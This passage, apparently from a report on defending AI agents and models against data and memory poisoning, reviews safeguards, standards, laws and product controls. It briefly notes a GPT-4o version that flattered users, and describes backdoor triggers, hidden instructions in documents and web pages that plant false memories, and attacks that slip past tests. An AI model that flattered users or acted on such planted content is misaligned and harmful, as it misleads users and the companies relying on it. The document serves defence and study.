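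Even without the correction, the theorem gives no guarantee for the paper's experiments, which used 7,473 maths problems in place of voters and often made 150 comparisons. If an attacker could change one result per comparison, the formula would give 2.08, but a probability can't exceed 1. With the doubled formula, it would take about 52 million voters per comparison to keep the risk below 5% for 150 comparisons with one hostile vote in each. The voters would also have to vote independently, which is hard to ensure if the same people vote repeatedly.

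The theorem covers training that uses only the results of comparisons between versions of a model. It doesn't cover supervised fine-tuning or the common reinforcement-learning methods GRPO and REINFORCE, and it wouldn't apply to the KTO or DPO training in the attacks on user feedback. A company could use BBoxER after one of those methods, but the guarantee would cover only the BBoxER stage, and a backdoor from earlier training might remain.

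BBoxER improves models, though usually by less than ordinary training. After 300 comparisons, the maths score of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 80.0% to 83.6%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 77.3% to 78.6%. For each comparison, the model has to answer every question in the training set again, which took 25–40 seconds on 16 high-end processors.

### Reviewing an update before release

All these bounds assume that only a few users are hostile. They can't prevent a change that most users reward, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. The developer therefore has to test the trained model as well as limit each user's influence.

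The review needs provenance for every training example. Each example's record should list the account, the model version that wrote the answer, the type of feedback and the model updates that used the example. It should also show whether an edit contains text from a web page. If the developer later closes a fraudulent account, staff can use these records to find everything the account contributed.

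Holding feedback for a while before training gives people time to notice mistakes. In the accounts example, the company paid the false account three weeks after the assistant saved the note, and the supplier called on day 30. A two-week delay would have let the company withdraw its approval of the payment before the developer trained on it. The delay would also slow the model's learning, and it wouldn't help with a security flaw that stays hidden for months.

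The developer should then run the new model on a fixed test set that users cannot influence. Specialists can write the questions and decide what counts as a good answer without using approval ratings. For the accounts assistant, the set should include requests where the helpful response is an unwelcome warning. The developer should keep the questions secret and hold some back for occasional use, because repeatedly choosing the version with the best score can produce a model that does well only on that test.

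The previous model should answer the same questions, so reviewers can see what has changed. An older approved version should answer them too, to catch slow drift that a comparison with only the previous model would miss.

A staged release limits the harm from problems that testing didn't catch. The developer might give the update to 1% of users for a week, then to 10%, while checking outcomes such as reversed payments and security flaws as well as user satisfaction. Rare problems can still go undetected. If a failure occurs once in every 1,000 relevant requests, there is about a 61% chance that it won't occur in the first 500.

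Finally, the developer needs a saved copy of the earlier weights, called a checkpoint, and the settings to run it. The developer can then restore the old model quickly if the new one causes harm.

### Why tests miss an unknown trigger

A backdoored model can pass all these tests because it behaves normally until a request contains the trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists normal performance on requests without the trigger among the standard measures of a successful attack. An attacker therefore has good reason to keep the model's ordinary test scores unchanged.

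Testers can't try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word sequences, so even a million test requests would cover almost none of them. Looking for strange words wouldn't reliably find triggers either, because the one Sanderson and colleagues used, "I need an honest answer, no games," is something a real user might type. Fendley and colleagues also describe triggers that depend on sentence structure or a broad idea, with no fixed wording.

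Testing attacks on a small copy of the model can be misleading too. Earlier research reported that backdoors transferred almost perfectly between languages in larger models, but Li and colleagues found no such transfer in models with 1 billion to 4 billion parameters. A developer who tried that attack only on a small model might wrongly conclude that the full-size one was safe.

A developer can at least test the training process by having staff use ordinary accounts to try to teach a test model a harmless response to a secret phrase. If they succeed, the caps and filters are too weak, but a failure shows only that this attempt didn't work.

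Partition voting has an advantage here because it checks the vote on the actual request, including any trigger, so the developer doesn't have to discover the trigger in advance. The majority must still be large enough when the trigger appears. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this protection extends to backdoors, as long as the attack requires poisoned training data.

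### Tracing and removing a contribution

After a model misbehaves, data attribution can help find the cause. One method, influence functions, estimates how much a particular answer would change if a training example had carried less weight. If the accounts assistant wrongly tells people to skip a check, an investigator could rank the training examples by their estimated influence on that advice, then look for user accounts that appear often near the top.

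Attribution starts from a bad answer, so it can't reveal a backdoor that nobody has triggered. It may also work poorly against an attack made of 200 votes that each had a small effect. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to trace poisoned images, and notes that removing an attack is harder when nobody knows the full set of manipulated data. Results on image classifiers may not carry over to a language model that has learned from millions of ratings.

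Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen training examples without retraining the model from scratch. *MUBox* (2025) tested it on image classifiers under favourable conditions, in which the model's owner had already identified the poisoned data. Even so, the results varied a lot with the type of attack and its setting. One method failed to preserve the model's accuracy when the number of poisoned images rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

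The owner may know only some of the poisoned examples. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) presents an unlearning method for this case. It removed more of the poison's effect than an earlier method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. However, an owner who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to confirm that the backdoor is gone.

Attackers can target the unlearning process. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit data designed to make unlearning slow, then ask for its removal. If some data takes longer to unlearn than other data, enough of these requests could overload the system.

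### Retraining from a clean checkpoint

Retraining is a stronger remedy because the new model never learns from the excluded data. Suppose a developer updates a model every week and discovers in week 12 that poisoned feedback first entered in week 4. The developer can go back to the week 3 checkpoint, remove the attacker's contributions and train again on the remaining data, without having to estimate or reverse the effect of each poisoned vote on the weights.

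The retrained model will be clean only if the checkpoint and the remaining data are clean. Schoepf and Foster note that any poison the developer hasn't identified can put the trigger back into the new model. If the developer can't tell which accounts were hostile, it would be safer to exclude all feedback on the affected subject, or to run the week 3 model without retraining until someone has checked the data.

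Some of the honest feedback may also be unsafe to reuse. From week 4, users were rating answers from a model that might already have learned the falsehood, and some may have approved it without noticing. The developer can find those ratings using the record of which model version wrote each answer, then either discard them or have people check the answers before reusing the ratings.

Retraining takes much less compute when the developer has kept users' contributions separate. With one adapter per user, the developer can delete the attacker's adapter and keep the others. With partition voting, only the groups that contained the attacker's accounts need new models. In a system like Ghitu and Wicker's, with 500 groups of 100 examples, removing an attacker who reached three groups would mean retraining three adapters on fewer than 300 examples in total.

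## What standards, laws and product makers require

Most developers have no legal duty to adopt these safeguards. Enforceable laws apply to only some uses of AI, and the most detailed advice on agent memory comes from organisations with no power to enforce it.

### OWASP's nine guidelines

The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (OWASP, 2025) lists the main security risks facing AI agents. OWASP published it on 9 December 2025 after working with more than 100 experts and practitioners. Entry ASI06 covers memory and context poisoning. Velida's *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents* quotes the entry's nine guidelines and compares them with Biotrackr, a health-data assistant that Velida built. The right-hand column below shows how the guidelines apply to the accounts assistant.

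| ASI06 guideline | What it could mean for the accounts assistant |
|---|---|
| Encrypt the data and give each account the least access it needs | Only the assistant and its auditors can open the store |
| Scan new memories before saving them | A filter checks the bank note for commands and secrets |
| Separate users and subject areas | Finance notes stay apart from hiring notes |
| Accept only authenticated, curated sources, and keep sensitive data for less time | The assistant doesn't save account numbers from unknown websites |
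| Record sources and look for suspicious updates | The note keeps its web address, and a burst of new bank details raises an alarm |
| Stop the agent's own output from automatically entering trusted memory | A summary of a web page doesn't become a trusted fact |
| Test with attacks, keep snapshots and have people review high-risk actions | The company rehearses a false bank-details attack and its recovery |
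| Expire unverified memories | The note disappears unless someone confirms it |
| Rank memories by trust, and require two checks before using high-impact ones | An account number needs a good source and a person's confirmation |

The evidence for these guidelines is uneven. Karunanidhi's filter rejected none of the plain false statements in its main test, and a strong preference for trusted sources hid genuine evidence. Keeping an agent's own output out of trusted memory has better support, because it addresses the source laundering that defeated several defences in Louck's tests. OWASP sets no pass mark in the guidelines that Velida quotes, so two companies could claim to follow them while providing very different protection.

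Velida's assistant shows that a developer can easily follow a guideline only in part. Biotrackr saves the assistant's answers and the names of the tools it used, but not the tools' raw output. Velida argues that attackers therefore can't plant content through saved tool results. But an answer can repeat a false claim from a tool, and the assistant reads that answer again if the user continues the conversation. Velida acknowledges this problem and suggests scanning old messages when the software loads them.

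Velida also sketches a way to make old messages less trusted:

current trust = original trust × e^(−0.01 × age in days)

The software would drop unverified messages once their trust score fell below 0.5, which takes about 69 days for a message that starts at 1. Like other rules that favour recent entries, this one could keep the false note about bank details and drop the supplier's older, correct number.

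For high-impact memories, Velida's sketch requires a trust score of at least 0.7 and either human verification or an age of less than 24 hours. New messages start with a score of 1 by default, so a false note could pass without human verification on the day the assistant saved it. OWASP's example, which checks both a provenance score and a human-verified tag, is safer because a recent date isn't evidence of accuracy. Velida hasn't built the sketched parts into Biotrackr.

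Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes a free tool that gives developers some of these functions. The tool records classes of source, takes snapshots and can restore them. Its benchmark contains 40 hand-picked attacks, too few to show how well it would resist attackers who adapt.

A buyer who wants something easier to check can use the AI Security Verification Standard, also from OWASP. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, including chapters on memory, change control and logging. Each requirement belongs to one of three levels, and OWASP advises that most production systems meet at least the second. The standard is voluntary, but a company could write specific requirements into a supplier's contract.

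### How MITRE and AWS treat the threat

MITRE's ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that gives security teams common names for what they find. *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080) is its entry for manipulating the context an agent's model uses, so as to change the agent's behaviour persistently. One sub-technique, Memory, covers changes that carry over to later chats.

MITRE's *Thread* covers instructions that stay within one conversation, which may continue over several sessions. It notes that a poisoned conversation can affect several people if they share it. A company that audits only its assistant's saved memories would miss these instructions.

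ATLAS covers defences in much less detail. According to PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of ATLAS data, ATLAS rates the Memory sub-technique as demonstrated and links it to one mitigation. MITRE also runs D3FEND, a separate catalogue of defensive methods. D3FEND connects attacks with defences through entries called artifacts, but its page for AML.T0080 has none defined.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells developers in *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* to divide memory by session, user, customer, agent or group, whichever suits the work. Each agent gets permission to reach only certain sections. If an agent requests a section outside its permissions, the access system blocks the request, even if a bug in the agent's own code caused it. Agents may share a section if someone has deliberately set it up that way.

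For sensitive memories, AWS recommends computing a code from the text and a secret key when the agent saves an entry, then recomputing it when the agent reads the entry. A mismatch shows the text has changed. AWS also suggests alarms for attempts to read another section of memory and for unusually frequent writes.

AWS overstates what the codes do when it says they catch poisoning attempts. Like signatures, they reveal later edits, but not a false number that the assistant itself saved. The separate sections would limit how many people that number could reach.

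### Advice from governments

The broadest government advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced it on 1 May.

The six agencies want developers to log which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, and operators to monitor its interactions with memory. They recommend keeping agents in areas without write access to the logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs before it goes ahead. If an agent starts behaving unpredictably, the company should be able to return it to a known good version. They also recommend comparing the agent's current objectives with an approved baseline, which could reveal the slow drift that step-by-step checks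 miss.

The agencies say agents should consider how trustworthy a source is when they make decisions. They also recommend a central policy check on each request at runtime, and they want designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. Without these other measures, considering a source's trustworthiness would be weak protection, since Xu and colleagues found that source labels hardly helped when the agent merely read them.

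Their strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In one of their scenarios, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems and email. An attacker takes over a minor tool, inherits the agent's permissions and approves payments, while the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent did the work. A company that followed the advice literally would not let the accounts assistant prepare payments, but could still use it to look up delivery terms.

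The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its general security controls to AI. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, released in August 2025, lists planned sets of controls, including ones for single agents and groups of agents. The detailed outline that NIST (2026) released in January covered predictive AI, such as software that scores or classifies cases, so it didn't settle what an agent's memory should record.

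### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act turns some of this advice into law, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These are systems used for listed purposes, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The recruitment system in David C's example, which approved a candidate because of hidden text in a CV, would probably count as high-risk.

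Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people monitor the system in use and identify situations that create a risk or amount to a substantial modification. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection laws, provide otherwise. Article 26 sets a similar minimum for organisations that use the system.

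The EU AI Act doesn't list memory writes among the events to record, and it doesn't require a tamper-evident log. A developer could reasonably conclude that a hiring agent's log must include memory writes, because a poisoned memory can create the sort of risk Article 12 describes. Even then, the six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. If a false memory stayed dormant for eight months, the company might delete the record of how it got there before anyone saw its effects.

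Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop. Suppose a hiring agent ranks applicants from one university highly, recruiters interview those at the top, and the agent then learns from a record full of successful hires from that university. The provider must take measures against this even if no attacker is involved.

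The same article requires systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, which the Act describes as manipulation of the training data set. The Act doesn't name persistent memory, and a memory store isn't obviously a training data set. The general duty to resist outsiders should still cover an attack on a memory store, and a separate reference to inputs designed to make a model fail might also cover it.

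Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal limit on learning. A provider must assess a high-risk system before release and again after any substantial modification. Changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will keep meeting the Act's requirements as it changes.

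A provider might therefore specify that a hiring agent can learn each recruiter's preferred interview times but not new grounds for rejecting applicants. If the agent later wrote itself a rule to reject people with career gaps, the exemption wouldn't cover that change. It is less clear whether every new memory counts as learning under the Act. Providers would be wise to assume that saved rules and skills do, because they can change a system's decisions as much as retraining can.

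None of these duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets medical device software change within agreed limits. Manufacturers normally need a new review before they make a significant change to a device. Since a 2022 change in the law, they can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with their application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, they can make the changes it describes without applying again.

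Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024 for devices with AI, a plan has three parts:

- A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, including whether they will happen automatically and whether they will apply to every device or only to some.
- A protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change. It covers how the manufacturer will collect and separate data, retrain the model, measure performance against set criteria, and update devices and tell users.
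- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and of how the protocol will control those risks.

Suppose a hospital monitor detects 95% of dangerous changes in patients' breathing but gives too many false alarms. The manufacturer plans to reduce them by retraining the monitor on new patient data, and promises to release a new version only if detection stays at 95% or above on a separate test set. A version that detects 94% fails, however few false alarms it gives. Changing the monitor to predict breathing problems 15 minutes ahead is outside the plan and would need a new review.

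This is stricter than the usual practice with AI products because the manufacturer has to choose the test and the pass mark before it knows the result. A plan with a fixed limit on flattery could have stopped OpenAI from releasing its flattering version of GPT-4o, but only if someone had anticipated the problem.

The FDA also reviews the company's plan. But under the EU AI Act, providers do the initial assessment themselves for most of the listed purposes, so a weak description of future changes could go unchallenged until a regulator looks at it.

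Neither system would reliably detect a backdoor with an unknown trigger, and neither requires a statistical limit on the influence of each user's feedback. Both are better suited to a model retrained every few months than to an agent that saves new notes every hour. A developer could adapt the FDA's method by setting limits on the learning process, such as which channels may create a rule and which tools a new skill may use, and by testing that process before release.

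### Agents outside both regimes

The accounts assistant falls outside both. Paying a company's invoices is not one of the purposes listed in the AI Act, and the assistant is not a medical device. It would not be a device even if a hospital used it, because US law excludes software for billing and other administrative work from the definition.

Most coding agents, travel assistants and general chatbots are also outside both regimes, unless someone supplies or uses them for a regulated purpose. The AI Act exempts some systems in the sensitive fields it lists from its high-risk rules, if they do only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents, pose no significant risk and don't profile people. An agent could lose this exemption because of what it learns. If an agent that sorts job applications starts saving notes on which applicants look promising, its provider would need to reconsider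 whether the exemption still applies.

Other laws still apply to these agents, including European data protection law. It lets people see the personal data a company holds about them and, in many cases, have it deleted. Deletion can conflict with keeping permanent logs. But the law doesn't require a company to check whether an assistant's note about a supplier is true.

### What the main products offer

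For most users, the product's own settings therefore matter more than the law. The table covers the main assistants from four companies. "Unconfirmed" means the product may or may not have the control.

| Question | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Microsoft Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can users see and delete memories? | Yes for saved memories, only partly for details from past chats | Yes, through an editable summary | Yes for saved information, unconfirmed for all details from past chats | Yes for saved memories, unconfirmed for all details from past chats |
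| Does each memory show its source? | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Can web or tool content cause a write? | Yes | Yes, in tests | Yes, in a 2025 demonstration | Users have reported it, but Microsoft could not reproduce several cases |
| Do administrators get logs? | Yes for conversations on some business plans, unconfirmed for memory writes | Yes for activity on some business plans, unconfirmed for memory writes | Yes for activity on some business plans, unconfirmed for memory writes | Yes for interactions on business plans, unconfirmed for memory writes |
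| Do conversations train models? | Personal accounts unless the user opts out, business accounts not by default | Personal accounts if the setting is on, business accounts not by default | Personal accounts if the activity setting is on, business accounts not without permission | Personal accounts unless the user opts out, Microsoft 365 Copilot not for its underlying models |

These settings can differ by country and plan, and companies change them often, so a buyer should check the current contract and test the product. One test is to have the assistant read a web page containing a harmless false preference, then see whether the preference appears in its memory and whether the administrator's log records the change.

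The answers on outside content come from different kinds of evidence. For ChatGPT, OpenAI lists files and connected apps among the material that memory can draw on. The answer for Claude is based on attacks that Pulipaka and colleagues ran by hand. The answer for Gemini is based on a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who hid instructions in a document. The instructions took effect when the user gave a common reply such as "yes". The answer for Copilot is based on Microsoft's report on recommendation poisoning.

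A list of memories is much less useful without their sources. A user who finds "prefers Supplier X" may not remember whether they said it or the assistant took it from an email. The user can delete that entry, but can't find other memories from the same email without knowing the source.

Programmers can inspect Claude Code's memory more directly because it consists of ordinary text files. Those files also made the MemoryTrap attack possible. The co-lead of ASI06, writing for OWASP, says Anthropic fixed that route correctly but argues that scripts and settings that run automatically need the same scrutiny as the memory files. Those scripts and settings would not appear in a list of saved memories.

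### Audit has the most support and provenance the least

Audit is the best covered of the three requirements. OWASP, AWS and the six agencies ask for records of what an agent does, and the AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems. The four companies sell some form of log to business customers. The main weakness is that a log of conversations or actions may not show when a memory changed.

The FDA's change control plans are the strongest single model for limits on learning, but they apply only to medical devices. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have a reason to define changes in advance. Developers of other agents can mostly decide how much their products learn, and a user's main control is the choice not to contribute training data.

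Existing rules and guidance cover provenance less than audit or limits on learning. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document where their training data came from, but neither the Act nor the FDA's rules require an origin label on each item in an agent's memory. OWASP asks for source attribution and tells developers not to trust an agent's own output automatically. Following this advice would have helped with the accounts assistant's false note about a bank account. But a developer who ignores it can log every payment the assistant makes and still have no record that the account number came from a stranger's web page.
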